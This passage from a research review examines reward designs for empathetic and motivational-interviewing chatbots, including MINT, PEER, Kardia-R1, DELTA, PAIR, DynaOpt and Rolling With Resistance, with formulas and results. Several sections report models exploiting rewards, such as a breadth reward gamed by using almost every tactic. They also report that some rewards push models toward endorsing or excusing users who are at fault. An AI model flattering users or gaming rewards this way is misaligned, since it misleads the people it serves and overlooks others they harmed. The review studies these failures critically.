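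MINT raised the empathy score by an average of 25.3% over the plain prompt. Most of that gain came from the quality reward, since training on quality alone raised the score by about 23%. The novelty reward mainly affected repetition. Training on quality alone made both models repeat tactics more, and adding the novelty reward reversed the increase. The larger model's repetition rate fell to 26% below its starting level, while the smaller model's only returned to its starting level.

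The quality reward seems to have increased repetition by making the models use more tactics in each reply. Models trained on it alone used about 6.5 of the ten tactics per turn, so even choosing tactics at random would have produced a reuse rate of about 0.65. By the same rough estimate, the larger MINT model, which used 4.7 tactics per turn, repeated itself slightly less than it would have by chance.

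MINT may also have introduced a new habit of encouraging the user to say more. Its models averaged about 4.85 out of 5 for this, compared with about 1.6 for the plain prompt, so nearly every reply must have done it. Inviting someone to talk is usually better than repeating advice, but a user may tire of the invitations after ten turns.

A policy can also exploit a reward for variety. The breadth reward gave credit for using many tactics within one reply, and the models used almost nine of the ten tactics every time. Their replies became more repetitive from turn to turn and much more self-centred, probably because self-disclosure is one of the ten. Empathy fell below the level of the plain prompt.

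These tests used fixed transcripts, so no model had to respond to a conversation shaped by its own earlier replies. Zhan and colleagues leave live conversations to future work, partly because asking distressed people to confide in an experimental chatbot raises ethical problems. A prompt that listed the tactics already used achieved a reuse rate of 0.40 without any training, so developers who mainly want to reduce repetition may not need reinforcement learning.

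### Penalising similar replies

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PEER*, reduce the reward of replies that resemble others. Their model first analyses the conversation, infers the seeker's emotion and chooses a strategy, and then replies. A second model scores these steps and the final reply. The researchers noticed that replies became more repetitive late in training, so they divided each reward r by two penalties:

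adjusted reward = r / ((1 + τh)(1 + τg)).

Here h is the reply's average similarity to earlier messages in the conversation, and g is its average similarity to the other candidate replies in its group. The factor τ depends on the average length of the group's replies. It is close to 0 when the replies are very short, so a reply like "hello" receives little penalty, and close to 1 when they average 20 words or more.

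Suppose one long reply scores 2.5 but closely resembles the competing replies, with h = 0.3 and g = 0.8. Its adjusted reward is 2.5 / (1.3 × 1.8) = 1.07. A more distinctive reply scores only 2.0, with h = 0.2 and g = 0.4, but its adjusted reward is higher, at 2.0 / (1.2 × 1.4) = 1.19.

The table gives results from ESC-Eval, a benchmark in which language models judge five-round support conversations.

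| Version | Diversity | Empathy | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.4 | 91.2 | 98.8 |
| After imitation training | 62.6 | 79.9 | 87.5 |
| After reinforcement learning | 67.9 | 91.0 | 96.3 |
| With the similarity penalty | 78.5 | 92.7 | 91.6 |

The penalty restored diversity to about the original model's level without reducing empathy. But most of the earlier loss of diversity occurred during imitation training, and reinforcement learning recovered some of it even without the penalty. On a separate test of single replies, word overlap between replies barely changed, from 0.156 to 0.151. The judges may have noticed a kind of variety that word overlap doesn't measure, or the improvement may be smaller than the benchmark scores indicate.

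The safety score fell by almost five points when Wang and colleagues added the similarity penalty. They didn't test why. One possible reason is that some messages need a standard answer. If a seeker mentions suicide, all the candidate replies should probably recommend urgent help, but the penalty pushes the policy toward different replies.

PEER and MINT also compare replies only within a conversation or among candidates for the same message. Neither directly penalises a model for giving thousands of users the same opening sentence, a kind of repetition that distinct-1 detects.

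### Specific replies can still excuse the user

None of these remedies addresses endorsement. The user who screamed at her sister might receive this reply: "After being kept waiting yet again, anyone would have snapped, and ignoring your calls is cruel of her." The reply is fluent, specific to the quarrel and free of stock phrases, but it puts all the blame on the sister. A measure of variety provides no basis for ranking it below a reply that mentions the screaming.

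MINT's novelty reward could favour endorsing the user twice in a row. It lists "You're not overreacting" as an example of validation and "It wasn't your fault" as an example of reappraisal, so a model that said the first in one turn and the second in the next would get credit for changing its approach. None of the ten tactics is defined as pointing out something the user did wrong.

In a quarrel, a stock phrase may be the safer reply, because "I'm sorry to hear that" takes nobody's side. For the seeker who felt paranoid, PARTNER's more specific rewrite blamed the friends, while BART's consisted of stock phrases, including "I'm here for you", and blamed no one. That is only one post, but a specific reply has to say something about what happened, so it has more chances to take a side. Zhang and colleagues found mixed results for MINT. When at-fault posters had asked for honesty, the smaller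 MINT model endorsed them more often than its base model did, while the larger one showed little or no increase.

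## Does recognising or matching the user's emotion make a reply empathetic?

A reply can be specific about the user's feelings as well as about events, so some designers score how well a model recognises or matches those feelings. Recognising an emotion means working out, for example, that the user feels guilty. Matching it means replying in a tone that expresses the same or a similar emotion.

### Emotion accuracy

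Most of this work uses the emotion labels in EmpatheticDialogues, the collection of conversations that Ma and colleagues used to train EmpRL. Rashkin, Smith and colleagues (2018) describe the collection in *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models*. They hired 810 American crowdworkers to build it. Each worker picked one of 32 emotion words, such as angry, furious, annoyed, guilty or ashamed, and described a situation in which they had felt that way. The first worker then chatted about the situation with a second, who saw neither the word nor the description. Each emotion covers between 1.9% and 5.1% of the training conversations. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) still uses ten of the labels to trace how a language model represents emotion internally.

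Emotion accuracy is the share of conversations in which a model predicts the emotion word the speaker started from. Always guessing the most common emotion would score about 5%, and the classifiers that Rashkin and colleagues trained scored between 40% and 48%. One that relies mainly on which words occur reached 43%, so words such as "mad" and "gross" probably account for much of the accuracy.

These figures may understate how well the classifiers recognise feelings, because "afraid" and "terrified" count as different answers. The labels are also imperfect, because a speaker may have felt several things at once, and Rashkin and colleagues let workers choose only from the words that had come up least often, to keep the emotions balanced.

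Emotion accuracy measures whether the model predicts the labelled emotion, not the quality of its reply. Suppose the label for the message about the sister is "guilty". A model that predicts "guilty" scores 1 whether it then writes Reply A, which takes the user's side, or Reply D, which only criticises her. A model that predicts "ashamed" scores 0 even if it writes Reply C, which acknowledges the user's feelings and names the fault.

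### A listener for each emotion

Several designers used the labels to shape the reply itself. Lin, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *MoEL*, built a model that begins with an emotion tracker, which gives each of the 32 emotions a probability. The model also has 32 "listeners", networks that each learn to respond to one emotion, and a shared listener that learns from every conversation. It combines their outputs as

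V = V₀ + p₁V₁ + p₂V₂ + … + p₃₂V₃₂,

where V₀ comes from the shared listener, each other V comes from the listener for one emotion, and p is that emotion's probability. If the tracker gives "guilty" 0.6 and "angry" 0.3, the guilty listener's output gets twice the weight of the angry listener's. A final network turns the sum into words. Training teaches the tracker to predict the labels and the whole model to imitate the human replies, without reinforcement learning.

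The tracker's first choice was right 38% of the time, and its top five included the right emotion 74% of the time. Lin and colleagues suspect that near-synonyms such as annoyed, angry and furious lowered the score.

One of their examples shows how much the chosen emotion can change a reply. A speaker describes trying to cheer up a friend's baby who had scraped his knee. Only the "caring" listener mentions what the speaker did, saying it was nice of them. The "terrified" listener says it must have been scary, and the "sad" listener says it is sorry to hear that.

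### Mimicking positive and negative emotions

In *MIME*, Majumder, Hong and colleagues (2020) started from the idea that empathetic people often mimic the emotion of the person they are talking to. They sorted the 32 emotions by intuition into 13 positive and 19 negative ones. For each message, MIME forms one mixture of positive emotions and one of negative emotions. The mixture with the same polarity as the user's emotion is the mimicking one. The model learns how much of each to use, so that a reply to bad news can reflect the user's sadness and add some hope.

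MIME puts angry and guilty in the same negative group, so its mimicry rule treats them alike, and a reply to a guilty user can draw on anger. It also counts "surprised" as positive, which causes errors. Majumder and colleagues found that MIME answered most surprised speakers cheerfully, including those whose surprise was unpleasant.

In another example, a speaker admits to being jealous of a friend, a surgeon who earns $200,000 a year. MIME replies, "i would be so jealous!" The human listener told the speaker not to be jealous, because surgery is a stressful job. MIME's reply matches the emotion better, while the human's questions whether the friend's life is as enviable as the speaker thinks, which some speakers would find dismissive.

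MIME recognised emotions less accurately than MoEL (34% against 38%), but three annotators rated its replies as more empathetic, at 3.87 against 3.71 out of 5. Without the mimicry, MIME's rating fell to 3.67. This is the best evidence here that matching the user's emotion can make replies seem more empathetic, but it covers only 128 conversations, and Majumder and colleagues give no margins of error for the ratings.

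A reply can match the user's emotion and still be formulaic. Lee and colleagues measured the gap in emotional intensity between messages and replies, counting a smaller gap as better. MoEL and MIME often did better than newer systems on measures of this kind, but MoEL was among the systems that reused templates most.

### Rewards for naming the emotion

Later designers turned recognition into a reward. Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Kardia-R1*, had a model write a summary of what the user wants and feels, then its reasoning, an emotion label and finally a reply. The reward for the whole output is

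r = ⅓ r_format + ⅓ r_emotion + ⅓ r_rubric.

The format term checks that the output has the required structure. The emotion term is 1 if the label is correct and 0 if it isn't. The rubric term, from 0 to 1, comes from a language-model judge that grades the reply for relevance, fluency, empathy, consistency with a persona, and safety.

A correct label therefore adds as much to the reward as raising the reply from the judge's lowest mark to its highest. Suppose one output has the right label and a mediocre reply that the judge gives 0.5, and another has the wrong label and a good reply that the judge gives 0.9. If both have the right format, the first gets a total reward of 0.83 and the second 0.63. GRPO reinforces whole outputs, so the update would make the mediocre reply more likely along with the correct label. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the label check can't assess how appropriate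 a reply is, and they added the judge to do that.

In practice, the emotion reward raised accuracy only slightly. The four models first learned to imitate conversations that GPT-4o had generated from EmpatheticDialogues situations, which brought them to between 64% and 66% accuracy. Reinforcement learning then added 0.1 to 0.6 points.

### Rewards for matching the emotion

A matching reward does grade the reply. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DELTA*, trained a counselling model on scenes from *In Treatment*, a television drama about a therapist. Three classifiers estimate the client's emotions from the face, the voice and the words, and each gives probabilities for eight emotions. The classifier for words does the same for the model's reply. The reward is the average, over face, voice and words, of

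1 − D(p, q),

where p holds the reply's probabilities and q the client's. D is the Jensen–Shannon distance,

D(p, q) = √(½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)),

where m is the average of p and q, and KL(p‖m) is the sum of p × log(p/m) over all the emotions. D is 0 when p and q are identical and grows as they diverge.

A simplified example uses only the client's words and two emotions, with logarithms to base 2. If the classifier rates the client's words as 80% anger and 20% guilt, a reply with the same percentages has D = 0 and gets a reward of 1. A reply rated as 20% anger and 80% guilt has D = 0.53 and gets 0.47. If the classifier had rated the client's words as 20% anger and 80% guilt, the two replies' rewards would be swapped.

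Yang and colleagues wanted replies compatible with the client's emotion "without rigid mirroring". But when the face, voice and words agree, their formula gives its highest reward to a reply that mirrors the client's emotion exactly, so a calm reply to a terrified client would lose points.

After training with this reward, the model's replies matched clients' emotions more closely, and a quality score from another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, rose from 75.9 to 77.3. The study didn't ask people how empathetic the replies were. Yang and colleagues argue that matching and quality go together, but their other results don't support this well. With a plain prompt, the two models that matched emotions best, Mistral and Hunyuan, had the lowest quality scores of the six tested. Yang and colleagues also say that Mistral's quality dropped when its matching score did, but in their table its quality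 rose from 66.1 to 69.6 as matching fell from 44.2 to 43.6.

Models can also learn matching from bad examples. *Empathetic Response in Audio-Visual Conversations Using Emotion Preference Optimization and MambaCompressor* (2024) has a language model write replies to the same sentence as if the speaker felt different emotions. The reply least similar to the original is then used as the worse reply in preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies.

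*EchoChat* (2026), a system for spoken conversation, has a narrower matching reward. Its reward model scores the content of a reply for empathy from 0 to 5, and separately gives 0 or 1 for whether the voice suits the user's inferred emotional state. A reply telling the user that screaming was unfair could get a 1 for voice if spoken gently, though a softer message might still score higher on content.

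### Does recognition improve the replies?

Rashkin and colleagues tested this by putting a predicted emotion in front of each message, as in "proud I finally got promoted!" For comparison, they also tried a topic predicted by a classifier trained on newsgroup posts. Two of their models chose replies from a stock of human-written ones, and the third generated its own. The table shows crowdworkers' ratings of the replies' empathy, from 1 to 5.

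| Model | No label added | Emotion added | Topic added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, chooses replies | 3.76 | 3.44 | 3.72 |
| Larger model, chooses replies | 3.71 | 3.93 | 4.03 |
| Model that generates replies | 3.25 | 3.16 | 3.09 |

The emotion label helped only the larger model, and the topic label helped that model at least as much. The standard errors are about 0.1, so most of the differences could be due to chance.

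Other researchers trained a model to predict the user's emotion while it learned to reply. In Lin and colleagues' tests, this raised rated empathy from 3.32 to 3.36, and MoEL's separate listeners raised it to 3.44. In *HappyBot*, Shin, Xu and colleagues (2019) found no gain from adding emotion prediction (2.98 against 3.01).

Shin and colleagues also tried rewarding positive wording in the reply, whatever the user felt. When a speaker described freezing before a roller-coaster ride, the resulting model answered, "That sounds like a lot of fun!" Its average empathy rating was still 3.18, higher than that of the model trained to recognise emotions. The ratings cover only 50 conversations, so the ranking is uncertain, but a model evidently doesn't need to recognise emotions well to get a decent average.

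Yuan and colleagues' results are mixed. GPT-4o picked the right emotion label only 15% of the time, yet a language-model judge gave its replies 3.29 for empathy. ReflectDiffu, a small model built for empathetic dialogue, was right 30% of the time but scored 1.81. GPT-4o had no training on these labels, so its accuracy may understate how well it recognised emotions. Comparing Kardia-R1 with training on a different reward is a closer test. With the small model Gemma 2B, the different reward gave accuracy 21 points lower than Kardia-R1's but almost the same empathy score (3.66 against 3.68). With the other three models, accuracy and empathy were both well below Kardia-R1's.

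In a separate comparison, three psychology experts preferred Kardia-R1's replies to GPT-4o's, especially for empathy. But Yuan and colleagues didn't test a version without the emotion reward, so the comparison doesn't show whether that reward caused the preference.

*EmoStance* (2026), which controls the emotional attitude of a reply, has a better evaluation plan. It uses blind human preferences as the main evidence, with separate questions about whether a reply's emotion is appropriate and whether the speaker would feel responded to. Even so, Kumar and colleagues found that outside raters agree only weakly with seekers about how understood the seekers felt.

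### The argument from recognition to empathy

If recognition were enough for empathy, a designer could reward emotion accuracy and expect good replies. The argument would run as follows.

1. The speaker feels a particular emotion, and the label names it.
2. A model that predicts the label has recognised the emotion.
3. Recognising someone's emotion amounts to understanding them.
4. A model that understands someone will reply with empathy.

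Researchers rarely state all of this argument, but some come close. Lin and colleagues hid the emotion labels during testing "to evaluate the *empathy* of our model", and *Knowledge Bridging for Empathetic Dialogue Generation* (2020) gives a similar reason for hiding them. But Lin and colleagues didn't accept the whole argument. They criticised the assumption behind earlier systems that a model which understands an emotion will also learn to respond to it properly, and they had people rate the replies of their own model, MoEL.

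The labels are accurate enough for the argument to proceed, since most speakers probably did feel something like the emotion they chose, even if they felt other things too. Whether a model that responds to the word "mad" has recognised anger depends partly on how "recognise" is defined, and a designer who cares only about the replies doesn't need to settle that.

A supporter can recognise a user's emotion without understanding it, because a label leaves out what the emotion is about. After a quarrel with her sister, a user might be furious with her sister or with herself. "Angry" fits both cases, but a supporter who can't tell which it is has missed what matters most about the quarrel.

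Understanding an emotion doesn't guarantee an empathetic reply either. A bully may know exactly how ashamed someone feels and use it against them. The writer of Reply D may have recognised the user's guilt perfectly and decided she needed an order.

Recognising the user's emotion plausibly helps, since a model that mistakes grief for excitement will reply badly. But distinguishing good news from bad is enough to avoid that mistake, and the ratings above don't show that finer distinctions reliably improve replies.

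### Angry or guilty?

A real emotion can also rest on a mistaken or unfair view of events. Suppose the sister was late because one of her children had been ill. The user is still angry, and a model that labels her "angry" is correct. But an angry reply would endorse the user's view that the sister was inconsiderate.

Angry people usually blame someone else, while guilty people blame themselves. The same message could reasonably be labelled as anger or guilt, and the choice of label can change which reply gets the higher reward.

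| Label | Approach | Possible reply | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | Match the anger | "I'd be furious too. She has no respect for your time." | Blames the sister |
| Angry | Acknowledge the anger | "Her being late again really got to you." | Leaves the blame open |
| Guilty | Comfort the user | "Don't be so hard on yourself. Anyone would have snapped." | Excuses the screaming |
| Guilty | Match the guilt | "I'd feel awful too if I'd screamed in front of her kids." | Keeps the fault in view |

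A reply that matches a user's anger tends to take their side, because it is hard to share someone's anger without agreeing that somebody deserves it. Comforting a user who feels guilty can remove a reason to apologise, since guilt often makes people want to put things right. Matching the guilt may reinforce that reason, so a reward for matching emotion doesn't always favour replies that endorse the user. These points come from reasoning about an example, not from an experiment.

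Rewarding replies for matching the user's emotion could be most harmful for the users who are least aware of their faults. The emotion label "guilty" gives some information about the user's conduct, which EPITOME's labels don't, but it depends on how the user judges that conduct. Someone who screamed and still thinks she was right will sound angry rather than guilty, so the reward would favour replies that share her anger.

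A supporter can care about an angry person without becoming angry. Lahnala and colleagues say in their review that feeling concern for someone may involve a different emotion from what that person feels, and that empathy doesn't require matching. Rogers's counsellors likewise accepted a client's anger without agreeing with it. The objection about mistaken views therefore counts against matching more than against recognition.

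Guilt can also be mistaken. If the user had only asked her sister to text next time, and felt horrible because her sister then stopped answering, "Don't be so hard on yourself" would be fair. She screamed instead, so the same comfort may excuse her. The label is "guilty" in both cases, so a reward based only on the label would score the comfort the same.

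## Do counselling behaviour codes make a better reward?

An emotion label describes the user, whereas a counselling behaviour code describes what a sentence in the reply does, such as asking, reflecting, advising or criticising. Several rewards use codes from motivational interviewing (MI), a method for clients who are unsure about changing a behaviour, often drinking or smoking. The counsellor draws out the client's own reasons for change and tries not to argue for it. A reward based on MI might therefore favour replies that help users reconsider their own behaviour, which EPITOME can't do.

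*Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC)* (Miller, 2000) describes a system for coding both the therapist's and the client's words in taped sessions, which takes at least three passes through each tape. Moyers, Manuel and Ernst (2015) describe a simpler system, MITI, in *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1*. It codes only the counsellor's words. They designed it to check whether counsellors in clinical trials practise motivational interviewing, to give counsellors feedback and to help with hiring.

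The table lists the main codes. All the example lines come from the MITI manual.

| Code | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | Invites a wide range of answers | "What do you think your mother really wants?" |
| Simple reflection | Returns what the client said, adding little | "You're furious about this" |
| Complex reflection | Adds meaning or emphasis | "This is the last straw for you" |
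| Affirmation | Names a particular strength or effort | "You've been working so hard at being a good parent" |
| Persuasion | Advises or argues without permission | "I would recommend that you always wear a bike helmet" |
| Confrontation | Disagrees, criticises, blames or moralises | "Think of your kids, for crying out loud" |
| Change talk (client) | Favours change | "I need to quit smoking" |
| Sustain talk (client) | Favours staying the same | "I'm not ready to check my blood sugar every day" |

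MITI coders count the counsellor's behaviours, without separating open from closed questions. They also give a segment of about 20 minutes four overall ratings, from 1 to 5, for how well the counsellor cultivates change talk, softens sustain talk, works in partnership with the client and shows empathy. Empathy here means grasping the client's point of view, which Moyers and colleagues distinguish from sympathy and warmth. "I'm so sorry" gets the top score for emotional reaction under EPITOME but doesn't raise the MITI empathy rating.

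### From coded sessions to a reflection score

In 2017, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues published early work on predicting counsellors' codes from their words. AnnoMI, a 2022 collection of 133 transcripts of good and bad counselling demonstrations, has become a common source of training data. Experts labelled what the therapist was doing in each turn and whether the client was speaking for or against change. A classifier learns these labels much as EPITOME's does, and the results are usable but far from perfect. *MIThinker* (Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) evaluated its counselling system with a classifier whose test accuracy was a little over 70%.

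A designer could reward the probability of a favoured code. Min, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues (2022), in *PAIR*, instead trained a scorer to rank replies by how well they reflect. They took 318 client statements from MI teaching materials and collected eight replies to each. Experts wrote two complex reflections, one simple reflection and two non-reflections, and crowdworkers wrote three pieces of advice, which also counted as non-reflections. If s is the scorer's output, from 0 to 1, for a complex (C), simple (S) or non-reflective (N) reply, training minimises

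max(0, μ − (s_C − s_S)) + max(0, μ − (s_S − s_N)) + max(0, 2μ − (s_C − s_N)).

The margin μ is the gap the scorer should leave between neighbouring levels. If μ is 0.3 and the three scores are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, only the first term is positive, at 0.1, so training pushes the scores of the complex and simple reflections further apart.

An early version of the scorer tended to ignore the client's statement, as EPITOME's classifier does. Min and colleagues added a second loss that treats a reflection written for somebody else's statement as a bad reply. The correlation between scores and labels rose from 0.51 to 0.74 on test data with such mismatches, but fell from 0.87 to 0.72 on ordinary test data. The mismatched pairs were random, so the scorer could often identify them by topic, which doesn't train it to detect how a client behaved. A follow-up, *Evaluating Language Models for Assessing Counselor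 Reflections*, compared scorers up to the size of GPT-3.5 and found that the small scorer trained with PAIR's method gave trainees useful feedback.

PAIR gives its lowest label to every reply that isn't a reflection, including questions, which EPITOME credits as explorations, and corrections. One client, whose mother died of breast cancer, is certain of dying from it too. A crowdworker replied that there are ways to prevent it and added, "Remember, you are not your mother." This reply got the lowest label. The reflection "You believe you will die from breast cancer, just like your mom" ranks above it, although it doesn't correct the client's mistake. This ranking makes sense for a trainee practising only reflection, but as a reward it would teach a policy to repeat false beliefs rather than correct them.

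### Training models to reflect

The team first used the scorer to steer rewriting. In Min, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues' *VERVE* (2023), a model masks the words in a trainee's reply that seem to make it unreflective, and a second model fills the gaps. It masks word i if

A_i ≥ C × (average A),

where A measures how much attention a reflection classifier pays to the word. C starts at about 1. If the PAIR scorer gives the rewrite a low score, the system lowers C by 0.1, which masks more words, and tries again. The gap-filling model learned by ordinary training on reflections, without reinforcement learning.

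VERVE raised the reflection score by 80 points on a 100-point scale, while the better of two earlier methods raised it by 45. It kept only 44% of the original reply's key phrases. A basic version without the repeated masking kept 74% but raised the score by just 17 points. The scorer was also used to decide when to stop masking, so the large gain is partly a result of the method's design. In one example, a client is struggling to lose weight and the trainee asks, "Are you sure you've given up all unhealthy food?" VERVE's rewrite replaces the trainee's doubt, which may have been justified, with agreement, telling the client that they have given up unhealthy food and are "sure that dieting doesn't work for you."

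Reinforcement learning came a year later. Min, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Reward Adjustment in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Counselor Reflection Generation*, trained T5-base to write reflections with three rewards: the PAIR score, fluency and coherence, the last two much as in PARTNER. The model writes ten replies to each client statement, and training minimises the average of

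(R̄ − R_j) × log p(reply j),

plus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. R_j is the reply's combined reward and R̄ is the average of the ten, so the comparison works as in GRPO.

Their method, DynaOpt, changes the weights of the three rewards during training. It uses a bandit, an algorithm that learns by trial which of several options pays off. At intervals, the bandit picks one reward to strengthen or leaves the weights alone. A reward picked with probability p has its weight multiplied by

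exp(γ / (K × p)),

where K is the number of options and γ sets the step size, and the weights are then rescaled to add up to 1. With four equally likely options and γ at 0.2, one pick raises a weight from 0.33 to about 0.38. The bandit's own payoff is the total improvement in all three scores on held-out data.

The table shows changes from the model before reinforcement learning, and two MI experts' ratings of 100 reflections from each of four systems.

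| Method | Change in PAIR score | Experts' reflection rating (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| DynaOpt | +7.8% | 32.1 |
| DynaOpt, with current weights and scores as input to the bandit | +6.1% | 29.9 |
| Equal, fixed weights | +4.5% | 28.3 |
| One reward at a time, chosen by a bandit | −3.0% | 25.3 |
| One reward at a time, in rotation | −5.0% | not rated |

The experts' ranking agrees with the scorer's, which is some evidence that the reward measures reflection. But a simple reflection scores 50 on the experts' scale, and even DynaOpt's replies averaged less than that. The experts didn't rate the starting model, so their ratings can't show how much reinforcement learning helped. DynaOpt's replies also copied the client's words more than the starting model's did.

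Some of the reflections were wrong about who had done what. In one example, a teenager wrote that the whole family needed therapy and that "my parents refuse to take action". The model trained on one reward at a time replied that the parents were fed up with the teenager's inaction. DynaOpt's reply avoided this mistake but didn't mention the parents.

### Excuse and regret

The user who screamed at her sister gives both an excuse ("because she was late again") and a regret ("I feel horrible"). A counsellor could pick up either one:

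- "Being kept waiting yet again pushed you past your limit."
- "You wish her kids had never seen you like that."

Both add meaning to what she wrote, so both are complex reflections. If she wants to stop screaming at people, the first invites her to say more about the lateness, and the second invites her to say why she wants to change. A reward that counts complex reflections gives both the same score.

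Such a reward can even score the wrong reflection higher. In an example from Moyers and colleagues, a client with diabetes won't check their blood sugar daily but could do it about once a week. "It's really hard to get that test in every day" is a complex reflection, but it dwells on the obstacle and counts against the counsellor's rating for softening sustain talk. "One change you're considering is checking weekly" is only a simple reflection, but it counts towards a higher rating for cultivating change talk. PAIR's training labels rank complex reflections above simple ones, so they would rank the first response higher.

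### Does disagreement count against the counsellor?

Confrontation in MITI includes "directly and unambiguously disagreeing". Suppose a designer gives 1 point for a complex reflection and 0.5 for a simple one, and subtracts 1 for each confrontation or persuasion. These weights are invented, and the codes come from one reading of the manual rather than from trained coders.

| Reply | Likely codes | Reward |
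|---|---|---|
| A: sympathises and takes the user's side | Simple reflection | 0.5 |
| B: sympathises without taking sides | Complex reflection | 1.0 |
| C: acknowledges feelings and criticises the screaming | Simple reflection, confrontation, question | −0.5 |
| D: criticises and tells the user to apologise | Confrontation, persuasion | −2.0 |

The criticism in Reply C didn't affect its EPITOME score, but this reward subtracts a point for it, which puts C below Reply A. Reply A takes the user's side but gets no credit for that, since MITI's coders don't count mere agreement or approval as affirmation. It ranks above C because nothing in it counts as confrontation.

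The rule on disagreement also has an exception that favours comfort. If a client says, "I'm a terrible mother", and the clinician answers, "No you are not", the reply counts as affirmation under the manual. If a client reports eating better and the clinician answers that their cholesterol is still too high, the reply counts as confrontation. Counsellors can therefore contradict clients who think too badly of themselves without losing credit, but not those who think too well of themselves, which includes users who are at fault but sure they are right.

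MI counsellors can get round this by asking permission first. In the manual's example, a counsellor who says "I have a concern about your plan to drink moderately" and asks whether to share it is coded as seeking collaboration. Advice or an opinion given with the client's permission is not penalised. A counsellor could ask the user whether she'd like to hear a worry about what the children saw, and voice it once she agreed. The codes therefore discourage blunt disagreement more than disagreement itself. A policy could learn to disagree in this way, but a reward for single replies would credit the request for permission even if the worry never followed.

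In *Rolling With Resistance*, Chen, Shen and Tang (2026) tested what happens when training penalises confrontation. They had models reply at 452 points in AnnoMI where a client argues against change. A language-model judge scored each reply from 0 to 3 for persistence (keeping the client's goal in view) and for attunement (respecting the client's position). Confrontation is high on persistence and low on attunement, while capitulation, such as agreeing that no change is needed, is the reverse.

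They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies without a separate reward. Its loss is

−log σ(β × (g_preferred − g_rejected)),

where g is the log of the ratio between the reply's probability under the trained model and under the original one, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the preferred reply. The preferred replies scored well on both measures. Chen and colleagues varied only which failure supplied the rejected ones.

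A judge then compared each new version of one model, Qwen3-8B, with the original. Each figure is the share of comparisons that the new version won, so 0.50 means no change.

| Version | Persistence | Attunement |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for the MI approach, no training | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Imitation of the preferred replies only | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Training against capitulation | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Training against both | 0.42 | 0.58 |
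| Training against confrontation | 0.40 | 0.61 |

Training against confrontation also reduced persistence in two other models, to 0.39 and 0.38, and attunement did not improve in one of them. Training against capitulation changed little, probably because the original models capitulated in fewer than 9% of their replies. In one published example, a client plays down having five or six beers in an evening. The original model answered that this can still be binge drinking, while the trained model began its reply with "That's a good point."

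This is direct evidence that punishing confrontation can make a model more willing to accept an excuse. The penalty may not be the only cause, because training the model to imitate the preferred replies, without using any rejected ones, reduced persistence even more. The change was also too small to show up clearly on the 0-to-3 scale, where the original model was already near the top. Three coders with counselling training barely agreed about persistence (0.13, where 0 is chance), partly because one of them counted pushiness as persistence. Their majority verdict still matched the judge's choice in 76% of the comparisons that had a winner.

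### A direction for the conversation

An MI practitioner would object that counting reflections and confrontations ignores the method's aim, which is to help the client towards change. MITI includes ratings for change talk and sustain talk because a counsellor can use good technique and still steer the client away from change. A counsellor who keeps reflecting a client's reasons not to change gets a low rating for softening sustain talk, however skilful the reflections are. Someone who spent the session on the sister's lateness would score much lower on this measure than someone who followed up the regret.

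Moyers and colleagues acknowledge that counsellors often have to trade off building the relationship against steering towards change, and they accept some early attention to sustain talk if it earns the client's trust. This is why coders rate a long stretch of conversation. Rewarding each reply separately would penalise that early attention, while a single reward for the whole session gives the policy little information about which reply helped.

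Few designers have put this direction into training.

| System | What it favours | Includes direction? |
|---|---|---|
| VERVE | A high PAIR score when rewriting | No |
| DynaOpt | PAIR score, fluency and coherence | No |
| MIThinker | Agreement with notes based on good counsellors' replies | Indirectly |
| *Rolling With Resistance* | Persistence and attunement, through preference pairs | Yes |

MIThinker is a small model that writes notes on the client before each reply, and a larger model such as GPT-4o uses the notes to write the reply itself. Yang and colleagues built reference notes from 110 good AnnoMI sessions by having a language model infer, from each counsellor's actual reply, what the counsellor might have been thinking. The notes cover the client's beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions and trust, and name a strategy such as an open question or a complex reflection. The GRPO reward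 is

r = format + alignment + reasonableness,

where each term is at most 1 and alignment is the share of those six items that match the reference. Choosing the right strategy is therefore worth a sixth of a point out of 3, and the strategy labels don't distinguish reflecting an excuse from reflecting a regret. Any direction has to come from the notes on what the client wants and intends.

Yang and colleagues used MITI's overall ratings only for evaluation. In sessions with simulated clients, GPT-4o's rating for cultivating change talk was 2.51 with a plain prompt, 3.09 with notes from a version of MIThinker trained by imitation, and 3.14 after reinforcement learning. Human counsellors in good sessions got 3.95. Most of the improvement came from imitation. Reinforcement learning lowered the share of complex reflections from 74% to 63%, closer to the good counsellors' 51%. A reward for every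 complex reflection would be unlikely to lower that share. *CAMI* (2025) also treats a very high share, 82% in one system, as a possible sign of overuse.

MITI has also been used for live feedback. In *PAIR-SAFE* (2026), a language-model judge applies MITI's criteria to individual replies, and the counselling model revises them before continuing. The judge's scores aren't used to train the model.

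Adding direction raises the problem of who chooses it. Moyers and colleagues tell coders to write down the client's change goal in advance, which must be a behaviour. They consider MITI of limited value when the aim is to become "a better person", or when the clinician doesn't want to influence the client's choice. Someone who complains to a chatbot about her sister may have no such goal. A reward for change talk favours the regret if she wants to stop shouting, but could favour the anger if she wants to stand up to her sister more. Chen and colleagues note that persisting with a goal is legitimate in MI because the client chose it.

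Other people's interests enter MI mostly through the client. *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (2026) gives this example of a reason for change: "My family needs me to be present at home, not outside smoking." A counsellor can build on the user's remark that her nephews looked frightened. If she never thinks of them, a counsellor who follows the codes can ask about them, or ask permission to raise the subject, but gets no credit for saying outright that the nephews deserved better.

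### Do the codes predict what clients do?

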